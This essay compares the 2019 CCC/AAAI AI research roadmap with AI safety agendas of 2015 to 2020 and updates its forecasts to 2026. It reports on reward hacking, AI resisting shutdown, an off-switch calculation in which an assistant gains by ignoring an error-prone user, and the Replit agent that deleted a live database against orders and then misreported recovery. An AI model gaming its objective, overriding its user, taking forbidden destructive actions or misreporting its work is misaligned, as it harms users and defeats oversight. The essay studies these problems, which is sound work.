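The August acknowledgments include two organizations that are not named in the May draft. One is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. The other is the US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley center, is also listed as an adviser to the project, but Gil and Selman had already thanked him in May.

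The timing suggests that the two organizations commented on the May draft, but the acknowledgments don't attribute any change to them. The new sentence on designing ethics in from the start may have come from the ACM committee, since it directly follows a quotation from ACM's code of conduct, but the code is public and any of the editors could have quoted it. The August list also adds individuals, including Karen Levy and Andrew Selbst, who study law and technology and could just as easily have prompted the changes to Finding V. Gil and Selman noted that contributors did not necessarily share the roadmap's opinions, so the Berkeley center's inclusion doesn't mean it endorsed the roadmap's treatment of safety.

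## How does it compare with safety-focused agendas of the same years?

The Berkeley center appears in the roadmap's acknowledgments, but its own 2019 proposals differ from the roadmap on safety. Gil and Selman mostly worried about AI systems that fail, such as a program faced with a disease that is new to it. The center, like the other safety researchers who wrote agendas between 2015 and 2020, also worried about systems that cause harm by doing exactly what their designers told them to do.

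### Four safety agendas

AAAI itself published the earliest of the four, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark's "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", in its *AI Magazine* in 2015. The article divides the technical work into four questions: whether engineers have built a system correctly, whether they have built the right system, whether outsiders could tamper with it, and whether people could still fix it once it was running. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner that tries to collect as much dirt as possible, and so could empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. Better engineering would not help, because the goal is wrong. The article then asks the same questions about much more capable systems, which might resist being switched off because a system that is off can't finish its task. Selman and Tom Dietterich, who co-led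 one of the roadmap's workshops, gave feedback on the article, so the roadmap's leaders knew about these problems.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues concentrated on accidents in machine learning. They described five problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
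- **Reward hacking:** it covers up a mess so that its camera no longer detects one.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner doesn't have time to check everything it does.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, asked for advice on AI standards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that nearly all AI research rested on a "mistake in framing." Designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimize, but people can't state everything they want, and sometimes don't know what they want until they have experienced it. The center proposed "assistance games," mathematical models in which the machine and the person share the same payoff, but the machine starts out unsure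 what that payoff is. The machine therefore has a reason to let the person switch it off. NIST had also asked about relevant roadmaps. The center recommended the 2015 and 2016 agendas and did not mention the CCC's, which was probably still a draft.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how AI could lead to human extinction and which of 29 research directions might help prevent it. They were most concerned about "prepotent" AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and could not be stopped even if everyone agreed to try. They thought the AI of 2020 posed no such danger. Their introduction named five earlier safety agendas, including the 2015 and 2016 ones, and the roadmap was not among them.

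### Where they agree and where they differ

The roadmap and the safety agendas all called for AI systems that could cope with unfamiliar conditions, and the roadmap is arguably stronger on this point. Amodei and colleagues discussed how a system might detect that its surroundings had changed, while Gil and Selman's workshops added records of where data came from and a timetable for measuring uncertainty. The roadmap has much else in common with the safety agendas. Critch and Krueger, for example, included explanations, accurate confidence reports, and ways to shut a system down or hand control to someone else, which the roadmap's hurricane system also allowed.

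In the roadmap, a system is uncertain about facts and its own competence, whereas the Center for Human-Compatible AI also wanted it to be uncertain about its purpose. For example, a medical program might assign a 99 percent probability to a drug extending a patient's life by a month and still be uncertain whether the patient would consider the month worth the side effects.

They also disagreed about human values. Gil and Selman expected society to write guidelines that AI systems would reason about, whereas the center doubted that anyone could specify human preferences completely. Some of the roadmap's contributors had noticed this difficulty in a passage on online forums, where they wrote that people's stated preferences may differ from the ones their behavior reveals, and that some people may not know their own goals. The roadmap also says that a navigation system can't know whether a particular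 driver is in a hurry today. The center cited these same difficulties as reasons not to give a machine a fixed objective, but the contributors treated them as problems for forums and markets.

The roadmap comes close to the problem of wrong objectives when it warns that designers may have formulated a problem badly, but its explanation is mostly statistical. Its warning that a single measure can miss complicated effects is more relevant. Gil and Selman addressed that warning to people who write rules for AI, though, and the danger is greater when an AI system is itself trying to raise its score on the measure.

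The roadmap gives even less attention to overseeing systems that outperform their overseers, which is surprising because the participants expected AI to surpass people at some tasks. By about 2034, they wanted systems to reason about ethics "perhaps more efficiently than humans," and by 2040, AI was supposed to run markets better than existing ones. The milestones for user control depend on the user recognizing mistakes, but a person reviewing such a system might not be able to tell a brilliant decision from a bad one.

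The word "catastrophic" occurs in the roadmap only as part of "catastrophic forgetting," the technical name for a neural network losing old knowledge as it learns something new. In the roadmap's most alarming scenario, a hostile government attacks a hurricane evacuation with malware and false information, and AI helps defend the city. None of the roadmap's scenarios has an AI system causing a disaster on that scale.

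### What could go wrong with Jane's health assistant?

One of the roadmap's stories is about Jane, who has type 1 diabetes and anxiety. An AI assistant has monitored her blood sugar and vital signs for years. It coaches her through stressful periods and once spared her a hospital stay by identifying a rare sesame allergy. Gil and Selman compared the assistant to a caring relative or close friend, but the story does not specify what the assistant is optimizing.

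Suppose its makers give it a wellbeing score, which combines Jane's blood sugar readings with her daily rating of her own mood. This is not a far-fetched target, since one of the roadmap's five-year milestones was to track users' "long-term happiness." The assistant could then go wrong in several ways:

| Failure | What the roadmap offers | What the safety agendas add |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor reads Jane's blood sugar too low | The assistant detects the change and corrects the readings | Little, since this is ordinary distributional shift |
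| The assistant learns to ask about her mood just after she wins a game | Jane can correct it, if she notices | Amodei and colleagues' work on reward hacking |
| It talks her out of trips and parties because they make her anxious | Jane can correct it, if she notices | Work on side effects, and an assistant that is unsure whether she prefers calm or company |
| It tests different insulin advice on her to see what works | Estimates of how uncertain each prediction is | Work on safe exploration, such as testing in simulation first |
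| Its advice becomes too complicated for her doctor to check | Explanations suited to the doctor | Research on supervising work that people can't fully check |
| Millions of people use it, and doctors forget how to manage without it | Trials in an AI-ready hospital, which might reveal the problem | Critch and Krueger's work on "human enfeeblement" |

The mood question is the clearest example of what the roadmap's methods would miss. Jane's score would rise while her anxiety stayed the same, and checks for bad data or overconfidence would not catch this because her ratings are genuine and the assistant predicts them well.

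The Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted independent auditors to study the users of any widely used AI product, and suggested following them for between one month and ten years. The auditors would look at addiction, memory, attention and relationships, so they might discover that Jane had stopped seeing her friends. One drawback is that the assistant would have changed many times before a ten-year study ended.

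The center's other remedy, an assistant that defers to Jane, works well in a simple case. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had analyzed the general problem in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016). Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to cancel Jane's trip to a wedding. It estimates a 70 percent chance that canceling would do her 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance that it would do her 10 units of harm.

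- If it cancels without asking, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it does nothing, the benefit is 0.
- If it asks, and Jane refuses whenever canceling would harm her, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Asking is best because Jane knows something the assistant doesn't. If the assistant were certain of what she wanted, it would gain nothing by asking, which is why the center objected to machines with fixed objectives.

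However, the calculation assumes that Jane is always right. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 7 − 10*e*. Once she is wrong more than 30 percent of the time, the assistant does better by ignoring her. A person having a panic attack, or with dangerously low blood sugar, might well be wrong that often. The center acknowledged that it still had to extend the theory to imperfect people. Until it did, the theory offered the least assurance that an assistant would defer to patients like these, who needed one most.

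### The forecast behind the disagreement

The roadmap differs from the safety agendas mainly in assuming that people will be able to recognize and correct an AI system's mistakes. Gil and Selman had reason to assume this, because they expected AI to be far from general intelligence even in 2040. Yet the chapter on self-aware learning calls general intelligence the field's "ultimate goal" and describes the proposed research as progress toward it.

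If their forecast was right, there was a good case for near-term priorities. Credit-scoring and criminal-justice systems were already affecting people in 2019, and researchers could study them directly, whereas they couldn't test methods for controlling machines that didn't exist. Early safety methods might even do harm. Critch and Krueger themselves warned that techniques that work on today's AI but fail on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. They also thought that some solutions to present problems would carry over, so near-term research would not be wasted even if the forecast was wrong.

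The reply is that a distant or unlikely danger can still justify some work now. Critch and Krueger cited a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. The roadmap's end date fell between those two dates. The median respondent also gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

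Multiplying even the lower figure, 10 percent, by 5 percent gives a 1 in 200 chance of machines that both arrive within nine years and eventually lead to disaster. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures combine people's answers in different ways and researchers are not proven forecasters. Still, governments prepare for less likely events with far fewer victims. How much to spend also depends on whether early research would reduce the danger, but a 1 in 200 chance would have justified making long-term safety the theme of one national center, or at least giving it a few milestones.

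The forecast also doesn't justify everything the roadmap treated lightly. An AI system does not need general intelligence to pursue a badly chosen goal. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's main example was software, already in use in 2019, that selects social media posts to maximize clicks. Critch and Krueger extended the point to extinction. They noted that a virus can kill a more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the animal's immune system can respond. An AI system might likewise be dangerous because it was very good at copying itself or manipulating people. This shows that general intelligence isn't a logical requirement for catastrophe, though it gives little indication of how likely catastrophe is.

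### How the forecast looks in late 2026

One of the roadmap's twenty-year milestones was for AI to discover causal explanations that experts would consider publishable. That forecast, for 2040, already looks too late. Mathematical results are not causal explanations, but AI had produced original ones by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres around another sphere in 11 dimensions so that all of them touched it, one more than mathematicians had managed. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Two months later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best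 high-school students.

The main counterargument is that AI remains unreliable. Models can solve very hard problems and still make mistakes that a careful person would catch, so people have to check their work before depending on it. But a system can have broad abilities without being reliable in all of them, and the roadmap's forecast has 14 years left.

Some of the problems the safety agendas describe have also appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

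This incident is closer to the side effects and oversight problems that Amodei and colleagues describe than to the misread data in the roadmap. Better sensors or cleaner training records would not obviously have prevented it. It shows that people may give a system the power to do damage before they can supervise it properly, but the harm was small, so it is not evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

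The roadmap's goals for explanation have had mixed results. It called for every AI system to explain its beliefs and its reasoning about particular cases by 2040. Workshop participants also wanted general assurances, for example that shadows never fool a program that detects pedestrians. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the internal steps behind a language model's answers. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The researchers could therefore show that the model's explanation was wrong, but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

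This suggests that partial explanations of particular cases are achievable well before 2040, while guarantees about everything a model might do are much further off. Gil and Selman also wanted to require interpretable or explainable models for all high-risk uses by about 2029. Regulators who insisted on a complete explanation would have to ban the most capable models from those uses, while accepting any plausible explanation would do little for safety.

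AAAI's treatment of these questions had changed by March 2025, when its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research published a report. Gil, Selman and Russell were on the panel. The report has one chapter on ethics and safety and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In the safety chapter, the panel wrote that the risks had become more urgent and that the technical and regulatory means of dealing with them were lacking. The panel singled out AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons.

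The panel also surveyed AI researchers and received 475 responses. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which is close to the view Gil and Selman took in 2019. Seventy-seven percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but about 70 percent opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until people could fully control such systems. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field.
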